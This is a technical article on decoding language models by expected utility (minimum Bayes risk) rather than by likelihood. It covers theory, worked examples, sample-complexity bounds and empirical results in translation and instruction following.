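# Decoding for expected utility instead of likelihood in language models

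## From a model's probabilities to a single answer

Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible answers, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks the one the user sees. Most decoding rules rely on likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to a whole output given the prompt. A smaller family of rules samples several answers, scores each by how good it would be on average across the answers that might be correct, and returns the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is the best-studied member of that family. Its scores usually measure quality, such as how close a translation is to a good one, but the method also allows scores that penalize a dangerous mistake more heavily than a clumsy phrase.

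### Tokens, likelihood and search

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the prompt and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One special token marks the end of the text. The likelihood of a whole output is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

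Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output, including the end marker. If a three-token answer has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its likelihood is their product, 0.36. Every factor is below 1, so each added token lowers the likelihood.

The obvious rule is to return the most likely output, which is the mode of the distribution. This is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. There are too many possible outputs to find the mode by listing them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) pointed out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of twenty words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe.

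Practical systems therefore approximate. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, without revising earlier choices. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say ten, extends each by every possible token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the most probable one is complete. In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with an imaginary model from before Joe Biden's presidency that is asked for the shortest name of a US president. Greedy decoding returns "James", because "Ja" is the likeliest opening token. Beam search finds "John", the likeliest complete answer. The correct answer is now "Joe", but the model gives it very little probability, so a better search for the likeliest answer doesn't help.

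Random sampling chooses tokens without a search. In its simplest form, ancestral sampling, the program draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so it produces each text with the probability the model assigns to it. Most systems adjust these probabilities to favor likely tokens more. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a low temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

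Sharpening is used because samples can be poor even when a model has learned its distribution perfectly. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of hundred-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of these stories will produce about ten misspellings per sample, and fewer than one sample in 30,000 will have none, though the most likely story has no errors. Similarly, if a model puts 5% of its probability on terrible answers, a user who is given a single sample will get a terrible answer 5% of the time.

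### Why the most likely text can be a poor choice

MAP decoding has the opposite weakness. It compares the probabilities of whole texts, but most answers can be worded in many ways, which split the answer's probability between them. Suppose someone asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model gives 25% probability to the text "Yes." and 60% to answers that mean "no", split evenly over ten wordings at 6% each. The remaining 15% is spread thinly over other texts. MAP decoding returns "Yes.", although the model gives "no" more than twice the probability.

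The most striking evidence comes from translation. Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search, which always finds the model's most likely translation. Adding words can only lower a translation's likelihood, so the search drops any partial translation that is already less likely than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences from a 2015 test set for translation into German. For 51.8% of them, the most likely translation was the empty string, which contains only an end marker. BLEU, a score for word overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with a beam search of width ten to 2.1 with exact search. The beam search had missed the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and those misses kept the system usable. With a larger and better translation model, the empty string was still the most likely translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

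Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a massive failure of the models. A year later, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attributed much of it to the decoding rule. They drew 1,000 ancestral samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On the test sets, the 1,000 samples together covered an average of 6.9% to 9.1% of the probability for English and German, and less than 1% for the other two languages. The empty string was rare. Depending on the language pair, it appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of the sentences, and for those sentences it averaged 1.2 appearances per 1,000 samples. An output with a probability of one in a thousand may well be the most likely of all if every sensible translation has a lower probability, so its rank is little evidence of what the model has learned as a whole.

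Yoshida and colleagues calculated how little contamination in the training data it takes to make a model's most likely output a bad one. If a fraction ε of the training examples is junk, drawn evenly from ten bad outputs, and a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a perfectly trained model's most likely output is a good translation as long as ε is below one third. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts, which lowers the limit to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Above that limit, the most likely abstract is junk, even if junk is so rare that nobody would ever see it in a sample. So no improvement in the models would remove the problem entirely.

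The same study used exact search to find the mode for 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model from 2023 that is small by later standards. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model with further training on instructions or conversations. LLaMA's non-empty modes came mostly on factual questions with a single answer. This fits the explanation, because when there is only one short way to give that answer, its probability isn't divided among paraphrases.

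Likelihood can still be useful for decoding. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the output and searched for the most likely text of that length. The results were nearly always fluent and on topic when the length was sufficient, though the search was computationally feasible only up to twelve tokens. A looser constraint worked less well for Stahlberg and Byrne. They ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, but many of the most likely remaining translations were still less than half the source's length. Likelihood can be a good guide on tasks where the training objective and the goal agree, and Josifoski and colleagues recommend keeping beam search for those tasks. They found outside information more useful when the goal had changed since training, for example when a model that had learned only to produce probable text had to avoid toxic text.

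### Utility, loss and the Bayes decision

Statistical decision theory keeps two quantities apart: how probable each possibility is, and how good or bad a given choice would be if that possibility were the true one. A utility function supplies the second as a number. Loss is its negative. The expected utility of a choice is its average utility, with each possibility counting in proportion to its probability, and the Bayes decision is the choice with the highest expected utility:

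best choice = the a that maximizes Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

where a runs over the available choices and s over the possibilities. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected loss come to the same thing. Statisticians call expected loss "risk", hence the name minimum Bayes risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, getting soaked is a loss of 10 units, and carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1. The expected loss is 3 without the umbrella and 1 with it, so the walker takes it even though it probably won't rain.

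MBR decoding applies the same rule to text, with candidate outputs as the choices and other samples from the model used in place of the unknown correct answer. MAP decoding also follows this rule, with a utility of 1 if the output matches the correct text word for word and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an output is then the probability that it is the correct text, which is its likelihood. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, called the corresponding loss very harsh because it penalizes a good translation that differs from the reference as much as a bad one.

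In the medicine example, if the correct text is "No, they interact", MAP decoding treats "No, don't combine them" and "Yes." as equally wrong. As Novosad (2026) puts it in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, MAP decoding leaves out how wrong each candidate would be if one of the alternatives were correct. A utility can rank those errors. Even a crude one that gives credit for agreement in meaning would pool the ten ways of saying no, and "no" would win by 60 to 25.

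A different utility does not always change the answer. *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions* (Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues, 2005) proved that if one output has a probability above one half, every loss that behaves like a distance selects that output, as MAP decoding does. If a rival output is at distance d from this favorite, choosing the rival adds d to the loss whenever the favorite is correct, which is more than half the time. In the remaining cases, choosing the rival reduces the loss by at most d, because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The rival therefore has a higher expected loss. In a speech recognition task with few errors, nearly two thirds of the test utterances met this condition or a related one, so changing the loss could not change their transcriptions.

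A distance has to be symmetric, though, and a loss that reflects harm generally isn't. Calling a dangerous combination safe is worse than calling a safe one dangerous. The umbrella example is asymmetric too, which is why a 70% chance of dry weather wasn't enough to determine the decision. With an asymmetric loss, the Bayes decision can reject an answer to which the model gives a probability above one half. This is desirable in a cautious system, but it also means that errors in the loss or the probabilities can cause a correct answer to be rejected.

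### From speech recognition to language models

Speech recognition took up the idea early because engineers judged their systems by word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong, but used MAP decoding, which minimizes the chance of any error in the transcript. Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, chose the transcript with the lowest expected loss under whatever measure the task called for. Word errors fell modestly but significantly when the search covered more candidate transcripts than in earlier versions. Later work usually cites *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition* (Goel and Byrne, 2000) as the origin of the method, although parsing research had used similar rules in the 1990s.

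The definition of loss was broad from the start. Goel, Kumar and Byrne describe it as how bad it is to transcribe one utterance as another, then choose to measure it by counting the word edits between the two. Instead of weighting all errors equally, Nanjo and Kawahara (2005), in *A New ASR Evaluation Measure and Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, used a weighted keyword error rate, which gives some words more weight than others. Their aim was to find information in speech, but weighting errors to prevent harm involves the same change from equal to unequal weights.

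Kumar and Byrne extended the method to translation. For each Chinese sentence, they took an existing system's 1,000 best English translations and selected among them with four different losses. Each loss usually gave the best result on its own measure. Selecting for BLEU raised it from 31.2 to 31.5, and selecting for word error rate lowered it from 64.9% to 64.3%. A loss that compared the grammatical structure of sentences reduced structural errors from 69.0% to 68.0%, but BLEU dropped to 30.7. These effects are small, but they show that the choice of loss changes the output without retraining the model, and that improving one measure can worsen another.

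Neural translation systems mostly went back to beam search, until results like those of Eikema and Aziz revived interest in rules that use the whole distribution. They drew candidates by random sampling, whereas earlier systems had used lists of the most likely outputs. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that several newer techniques for language models were special cases of MBR decoding, though the papers that introduced them never mentioned it. The method has since returned to speech recognition. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jinnai, 2025) tested it on Whisper, a neural speech recognition model that is still usually run with beam search.

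Almost all of this work used utilities that measure resemblance to a good answer. Kumar and Byrne had already noted that the loss could express whatever kind of error matters in a particular application, and harm to the person who acts on an answer is an obvious candidate. A utility that specifies how harmful each error is requires little more than a table of numbers. Whether selecting answers by that utility reduces harm depends on the model's probabilities and on how well the numbers match the actual harm. Improvements in BLEU or word error rate are not evidence that either is adequate.

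## How expected-utility selection works, step by step

An MBR decoder needs a model that can produce random samples and a utility function u(h, y), which gives the value of returning the text h when y would have been the right answer. For each prompt, the program

1. draws N outputs from the model as candidates;
2. draws S more outputs as pseudo-references, which stand in for the unknown right answer, or reuses the candidates for this purpose;
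3. computes u(h, y) for every candidate h and every pseudo-reference y;
4. averages each candidate's scores over the pseudo-references;
5. returns the candidate with the highest average.

Likelihood affects the selection only through sampling. A more probable text appears more often among the pseudo-references, so it has more influence on the averages.

### The objective and its two approximations

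The procedure approximates an exact rule:

best output = the h that maximizes Σ P(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over all y

Here x is the prompt, and h and y range over every text the model could write. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same rule but defines P as the probability that a human would give the answer y. Nobody can compute that distribution, so MBR decoding uses the model's own instead. It therefore assumes that the model concentrates its probability roughly on good human answers. A model that matched the human distribution would still supply bad pseudo-references, because people also write wrong and dangerous answers.

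The sum over all y is far too long to compute, so the decoder replaces it with an average over random draws, a Monte Carlo estimate:

estimated utility of h = (1/S) × Σᵢ u(h, yᵢ), where i runs over the S pseudo-references

If the draws follow the model's probabilities exactly, as in ancestral sampling, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any S.

The decoder makes two approximations. It searches a finite candidate set, which may not contain the best text, and it estimates each candidate's expected utility from samples. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the two are independent, so the number of candidates, N, need not equal the number of pseudo-references, S. Their utility was BEER, which scores a translation's resemblance to a reference. When they used the same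 samples as candidates and pseudo-references, translations kept improving as N rose from 30 to 405, both on BEER and on BLEU, which was not used for selection. They then scored 1,005 candidates against only 100 pseudo-references each. This took fewer comparisons in total and raised BEER further for all three language pairs, which suggests that adding candidates helped more than scoring each one precisely.

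Free text has to be selected from a finite set of candidates, since there is no way to average several sentences into a better one. For answers with a simpler structure, the best response can sometimes be computed directly. If the answer is a number and the loss is squared error, for example, the best response is the mean of the distribution, which may not appear among the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes the optimal response for several kinds of structured answer, and reports better results than from picking the best sampled text.

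### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to a blank reply and divides the rest among three paraphrases of a real answer: 0.25 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.20 to C. Utility is 1 for identical texts, 0.8 for different paraphrases and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate | If blank is right (0.30) | If A is right (0.25) | If B is right (0.25) | If C is right (0.20) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
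| Blank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |

MAP decoding returns the blank reply because it is the most likely single text. Its expected utility is 0.30, because it scores zero against every other text. Paraphrase A gets 0.25 from the chance that it is exactly right and 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.36 from the other two paraphrases, for a total of 0.61. A and B tie for the highest expected utility, so MBR decoding returns one of them. Even C, the least likely of the four texts, has twice the expected utility of the blank.

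A real decoder has to estimate expected utility from samples. If it draws ten and uses them as both candidates and references, it selects the blank reply when at least half of them are blank, which happens in about 15% of runs. With 100 samples, about 47 would have to be blank, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand.

The zeros in the table are also a choice. Suppose the blank reply is right whenever a real answer would be dangerous, and giving a real answer in that case has a utility of −2 instead of 0. A's expected utility then drops to 0.01 and the blank reply wins with 0.30, even though the probabilities and the procedure haven't changed. The table is no longer symmetric, because giving the blank reply when an answer was wanted still scores 0.

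### Voting and best-of-N in the same formula

Self-consistency, or majority voting, uses the same exact-match utility as MAP decoding but applies it only to the final answer. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer many times, and a program extracts the answers and returns the most frequent one. Bertsch and colleagues showed that this is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two outputs have the same final answer. Comparing only the answers makes a large difference because thousands of different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, and voting adds their probabilities together.

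Best-of-N fits the formula with a utility that ignores y. If u(h, y) = r(h), where r is the score from a reward model, the average over pseudo-references is also r(h), so the decoder doesn't need them. The language model's probabilities then determine only which candidates are available, and the score has to account for any uncertainty about the right answer. MBR decoding could in principle capture that uncertainty through disagreement among the pseudo-references, for example when a medical answer is good for most patients and dangerous for a few.

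The two rules also need different numbers of samples. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of its closest rival. To fail with a probability of at most δ,

- voting needs no more than 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ² samples;
- best-of-N needs no more than 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ samples.

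For a gap of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, that comes to about 600 samples for voting and 60 for best-of-N. Best-of-N needs fewer because the correct answer has to appear only once, whereas voting takes enough samples to show which of two answers is more frequent. But the comparison assumes a reward that is highest at the correct answer and nowhere else. Huang and colleagues justify this by noting that, when the correct answer is also the most likely one, the model's probability for each answer would serve as such a reward. Best-of-N is then given the probabilities that voting has to estimate from samples. A learned reward model can also rate a wrong answer highest.

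Voting works only when the correct answer is the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a correct answer with 30% of the probability can win if the wrong answers are scattered. It also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes, but this is false whenever a wrong answer leads, because more votes then make the error more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small language models, voting over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most problems in a hard science benchmark. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", since it removes random variation but leaves systematic error untouched. Statistical tests on the votes don't fix this, because they have the same limit. The test in *CITE* (2026) for when to stop sampling can certify that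 an answer is the model's most likely one, which the paper distinguishes from certifying that it is correct.

### Counts, probabilities and temperature

Counting samples throws information away, because a program that runs the model can usually read off the probability of each text it samples. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, use those probabilities directly. They remove duplicates from the pseudo-references and weight each remaining text by its model probability:

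score of h = Σ P(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over the distinct sampled y

In their illustration, five samples contain one text twice, a second text twice and a third text once. The model gives these texts probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Weighting the texts by count gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while weighting them by model probability gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. In the blank-reply example, one copy of each of the four texts would be enough to compute every expected utility exactly.

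Jinnai and colleagues proved that, of all possible weightings of the sampled texts, this one is closest to the model's distribution in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In their experiments, counting needed about twice as many samples to get equally close. Even the closest weighting can be far from the model's distribution, because the divergence depends only on how much of the total probability the sampled texts cover. In the illustration, where they cover half, it is 0.69. Jinnai and colleagues also derived a limit on the resulting error in expected utility. For a utility between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.69 gives a limit of 1.18, which is larger than any possible error. In translation, coverage can be lower still because, as Eikema and Aziz note, models tend to spread their probability almost evenly over many candidates.

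Weighting by model probability also biases selection toward likely texts. When samples seldom repeat, a likely text is both more likely to be in the pool and given a larger weight, so its average influence grows roughly with the square of its probability. Short texts gain the most, since every extra token lowers the likelihood. On a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, those selected by counting averaged 87% of the reference length, and those selected by model probability averaged 78%. Multiplying each weight by e raised to the length of the text brought the second figure up to 85%. With 64 samples, ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, was 35.9 for counting, 35.5 for plain model weighting and 36.2 with the length correction.

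Model weighting had a higher BLEU score than counting in 43 of 56 combinations of translation direction, sampling method and sample size, but it usually scored lower with ancestral samples. When the task was writing restaurant descriptions from data, it reduced BLEU from 22.3 to 16.1 with 64 samples. Jinnai and colleagues suspect that the model's outputs on that task were too poor for the method to work. These scores measure quality. If the utility penalized harm, squaring the probabilities would give unlikely but dangerous possibilities too little weight.

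Sampling temperature affects the pool in a similar way. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) describes temperature scaling as raising each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If each of the four replies in the worked example were a single token, a temperature of 0.2 would raise the probability of the blank reply from 0.30 to 0.52 and lower the expected utility of the best paraphrase to 0.43. MBR decoding would then return the blank reply, as MAP decoding does. Near a temperature of zero, the samples are practically all the same, so MBR decoding has no real alternatives to choose from.

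A little sharpening does help in practice. With 256 samples per sentence, Jinnai and colleagues reached a BLEU score of 32.8 on German-to-English translation using ordinary MBR decoding and ancestral samples. Epsilon sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is below a fixed threshold, raised this to 35.8. The same samples served as candidates and as pseudo-references, so it's unclear which role benefited. Bertsch and colleagues argue that candidates should come from the high-quality part of the distribution, since one of them will be the output, but that pseudo-references should represent the whole distribution. Eikema and Aziz came to the same view after comparing several sampling methods against a precise estimate based on 1,000 ancestral samples. They found that pseudo-references from top-p sampling or beam search gave biased utilities, so they kept ancestral samples for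 scoring even when the candidates came from elsewhere.

Voting usually runs at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Higher temperatures add variety but can make the counts too noisy. In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that plain voting could then become less accurate.

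### How fast the estimate improves

Voting is the easiest case to analyze. Zhou and colleagues treat the share of votes for an answer as an estimate of whether that answer is correct, and split its expected squared error into two parts. If the model gives an answer the probability p and the decoder draws n samples,

error = p(1 − p) / n + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first part is sampling noise and shrinks as n grows. The second is the model's own error, and more samples don't change it. For a correct answer with p = 0.6, 40 samples bring the first part down to 0.006 while the second stays at 0.16. By then almost all of the remaining error is the model's.

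The winner of the vote can settle after far fewer samples than the vote shares do. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that if the correct answer has probability p above one half, K votes elect a wrong answer with probability at most exp(−2K(p − ½)²). For p = 0.7 and 50 votes, this bound is under 2%.

Zhou and colleagues also applied model-based weighting to voting, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct chains of reasoning that lead to each answer. In theory, the sampling error then shrinks exponentially with n instead of in proportion to 1/n. This advantage fades when the probabilities are very small, as they are for long chains, so the full method also discards the least likely chains. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 32 to 64 samples to match the best accuracy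 that plain voting reached with 64 to 128. With equal numbers of samples, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 26.1%.

For MBR decoding in general, Ichihara and colleagues bound the regret, which is how far the expected utility of the returned text falls short of the best possible when humans supply the right answers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ) / n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W

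Here n is the number of samples. The utility must be an inner product of embeddings, which are lists of d numbers that represent each text. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions, the least movement of probability, weighted by distance, needed to make one match the other. For large n, the first term dominates the sampling error. Doubling the number of samples reduces this error by about 30%, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. The last term doesn't depend on n, so it remains however many samples are drawn, as does the error from a mistake in the utility function.

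The bound is informative about how fast the error shrinks, but much less informative about how large it is. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1. Yet with 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, the middle term alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 2,600. The paper's simulations used four dimensions. The proof also assumes that the estimated utility of the best text is no higher than that of the returned text, which is guaranteed only if the best text was among the candidates. It therefore accounts for the error from estimating expected utility with samples, but not for the error from choosing among a finite set of candidates. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that MBR decoding tends to approach its optimum faster than MAP decoding approaches its own, but this compares two upper bounds that may both be loose.

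For a utility that weighs harm, the inner-product condition is the bigger obstacle. An inner product of two embeddings is the same in either order, so the theorem excludes any utility under which calling a dangerous drug combination safe is worse than calling a safe one dangerous. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Ichihara and colleagues also use, gives a simpler guarantee. It applies to any utility with a limited range, symmetric or not, provided that the pseudo-references are drawn separately from the candidates. For a utility between 0 and 1, 415 pseudo-references are enough to estimate the expected utilities of 100 candidates all to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The required number grows with the square of the range, so if a severe penalty widens the range to 10, the same precision requires up to 41,500.

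### Which goal makes which rule optimal

Even with a perfect model and unlimited samples, the best decoding rule depends on the goal. Trauger and Tewari show this by assuming that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities. Plain random sampling is then optimal for imitating the distribution of human text. A rule that always returns the same text fails completely at this goal, and temperature scaling is suboptimal for nearly every distribution unless the temperature is exactly 1. For giving a correct answer, however, a rule is optimal only if it always returns an optimal text. The same is true for any fixed utility, including one that penalizes harm, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average over the texts it might return and can't exceed that of the best one. MBR decoding uses random samples to estimate utilities, not to randomize its answer.

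The best text depends on the loss. Trauger and Tewari use a loss that counts how many stretches of N consecutive tokens differ from the correct text. When N is the length of the whole text, the most likely text is optimal. When N is 1, the optimal text has the most likely token at each position, judged separately. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the text "A B", 0.3 to "C D" and 0.3 to "C E", the most likely text is "A B". But the most likely first token is C (0.6) and the most likely second token is B (0.4), so "C B" has the smallest expected number of wrong tokens, even though the model gives that text a probability of zero.

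Trauger and Tewari also proved that a decoder that can only query next-token probabilities cannot find the optimal text for every distribution in time polynomial in the text's length. In the worst case, it has to examine every possible text. MBR decoding avoids that search by choosing only among texts the model has produced. In the last example, it would return "C D" or "C E", with an expected 1.1 wrong tokens, compared with 1.0 for "C B".

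## Where expected-utility selection beats likelihood, and where it does not

MBR decoding improves on likelihood-based decoding most clearly when the samples disagree and the utility function scores good answers above bad ones. It changes little when the most likely answer is already right, and with a poor utility function it can do worse than greedy decoding.

### Translation

Most of the evidence before 2025 came from translation. In 2004, Kumar and Byrne gained a fraction of a BLEU point. Around 2022, researchers began to use learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT as the utility. These are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings of translations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) write in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that MBR decoding produces better and more robust text than MAP decoding. Acceptable translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording, so the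 average compares texts with nearly the same meaning. The size of the gains is less certain, because human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues in 2024 showed that a metric used for selection overstates the quality of what it selects.

Many metrics give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places. Sakai and colleagues therefore split the MBR score into four parts: the score of the candidate against the pseudo-reference, the score with the two swapped, and two terms that favor candidates and pseudo-references resembling the rest of the pool. They varied the weight of each part for six translation directions and two years of test data, with 256 candidates per sentence from a 418-million-parameter model. The best weights depended mainly on the metric and much less on the languages or the task. More weight on the swapped score lowered the result with BLEU but usually raised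 it with BERTScore, which compares texts by their neural representations.

Weights tuned on English-to-German data from 2022 raised the 2023 score on chrF, a measure of character overlap, only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18. The baseline was ordinary MBR decoding, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method beats likelihood. chrF was also used both to choose and to grade the translations, so the gain doesn't show that readers would prefer them. Applying the idea to utilities that account for harm would also be risky. If a utility penalizes calling a dangerous drug combination safe, scoring in the opposite direction penalizes calling a safe one dangerous.

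### Language-model judges as the utility

Good answers to an open-ended instruction may share few words, so word overlap is a weak guide to their quality. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the utility instead. Their main judge, Prometheus 2, has 7 billion parameters and grades answers from 1 to 5. It can do this with or without a reference answer, so they could use it for both MBR decoding and best-of-N.

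They tested five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, a model produced 30 candidates at a temperature of 0.3, and in MBR decoding these also served as pseudo-references. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions and measures how often GPT-4o prefers an answer to one written by GPT-4, with a correction for length. On the other, MT-Bench, GPT-4o graded the answers in 80 two-part conversations from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five models, the changes from greedy decoding were:

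| Decoding rule | AlpacaEval win rate (percentage points) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width ten | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| Longest of 30 samples | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-N, Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR, BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR, text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR, Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

With greedy decoding, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 19.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and the 70-billion-parameter one won 22.8%. MBR decoding with Prometheus raised the smaller model's win rate to 23.4%, slightly above the larger model's rate with greedy decoding. In a test with the larger model, the gains from MBR decoding leveled off at around 20 candidates. Across all five models, the gains were largest for writing and smaller for mathematics and code.

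The utilities that needed less compute improved scores much less. In a separate comparison on the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, MBR decoding with word overlap gained an average of 1.85 points on AlpacaEval. Returning a single top-p sample, without selection, gained 1.5 points at the best of the settings tried. MBR decoding with Prometheus as the utility gained 3.35 points, so most of the improvement came from using a utility that could distinguish good answers from bad ones.

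MBR decoding also beat best-of-N on average with each of six judges. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, MBR decoding gained 0.41 on MT-Bench and best-of-N gained 0.06. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges grade more accurately when they can compare an answer with another, and that averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But a pseudo-reference is a doubtful standard, because it is only another sample from the model, although the prompt for the Llama judges describes it as the best possible answer from a human expert. Averaging guards against a bad pseudo-reference only if most of the others are good.

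MBR decoding lost its advantage over best-of-N when best-of-N used a better scorer. With Starling-RM-7B, a reward model about as large as Prometheus, best-of-N gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.28 for MBR decoding with Prometheus. Starling may suit chat benchmarks better. It also gives continuous scores, whereas Prometheus gives whole numbers and can't rank answers that get the same grade. Whatever the reason, selection can work without averaging over references if the scorer is good enough.

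The benchmark results all depend on GPT-4o's preferences. To check them, four volunteers compared answers from Llama 2 70B on 60 samples for each rule. MBR decoding won 18 of its comparisons with greedy decoding, lost 10 and tied 32. If the two rules were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur nearly one time in five. Best-of-N won 13 and lost 11. The human results point the same way as the automatic ones, but there are too few comparisons to rule out that the judge and GPT-4o both favor qualities that people don't.

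### Training on the selected outputs

Comparing 30 candidates takes up to 900 gradings per prompt, so Wu and colleagues tried to train the model to give the preferred answers directly. They started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions from 3,000 examples. Each model wrote 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and MBR decoding with Prometheus identified the best and worst. They then trained each model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They repeated the process for two more rounds with new prompts.

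After three rounds of training, the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate under greedy decoding had risen from 8.2% to 15.3%, above the 13.6% that the untrained version reached with MBR decoding. The smaller model rose from 5.2% to 8.9%, a little short of the 10.0% it had reached with MBR decoding before training. The same training on best-of-N choices brought the larger model to 12.8% and the smaller one to 6.4%. Contrasting good answers with bad ones helped the smaller model, which reached only 6.5% when it learned from the best answers alone.

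The human evidence is stronger here. The volunteers preferred the larger trained model to the original in 28 comparisons and the original in 6, with 26 ties. But the trained models' answers grew longer with every round, and the larger model got worse at mathematical reasoning. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to training prompts that contained hardly any mathematics. Training on selected outputs also builds the utility's errors into the model, so correcting a faulty harm weight means retraining the model instead of just changing a number in the decoder.

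### When good answers differ in kind

Unlike a language-model judge, similarity metrics usually can't use the prompt, and they work poorly when an instruction allows several kinds of answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose new router drops its connection every hour. The prompt requires a support model to give either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidates, two are lists of steps, three are emails and one mixes the two formats. MBR decoding with BLEURT selects the mixture, the only candidate that breaks the instruction.

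An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two emails or two lists of steps have a similarity of 0.8, an email and a list have 0.2, and the mixture has 0.6 with either. Each text scores 1 against itself. An email then averages 0.60, a list 0.50 and the mixture 0.67. The mixture has the highest average because it is moderately similar to every other answer, even though it isn't the closest match to any of them.

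When the answer is a number, the best response under squared error is the mean, which can lie between two peaks, where the model puts almost no probability. A compromise is sometimes right, as in "it could be either A or B", but it can also be dangerous. If a medicine is safe as a large dose once a day or a small dose three times a day, an answer that combines these into a large dose three times a day is unsafe.

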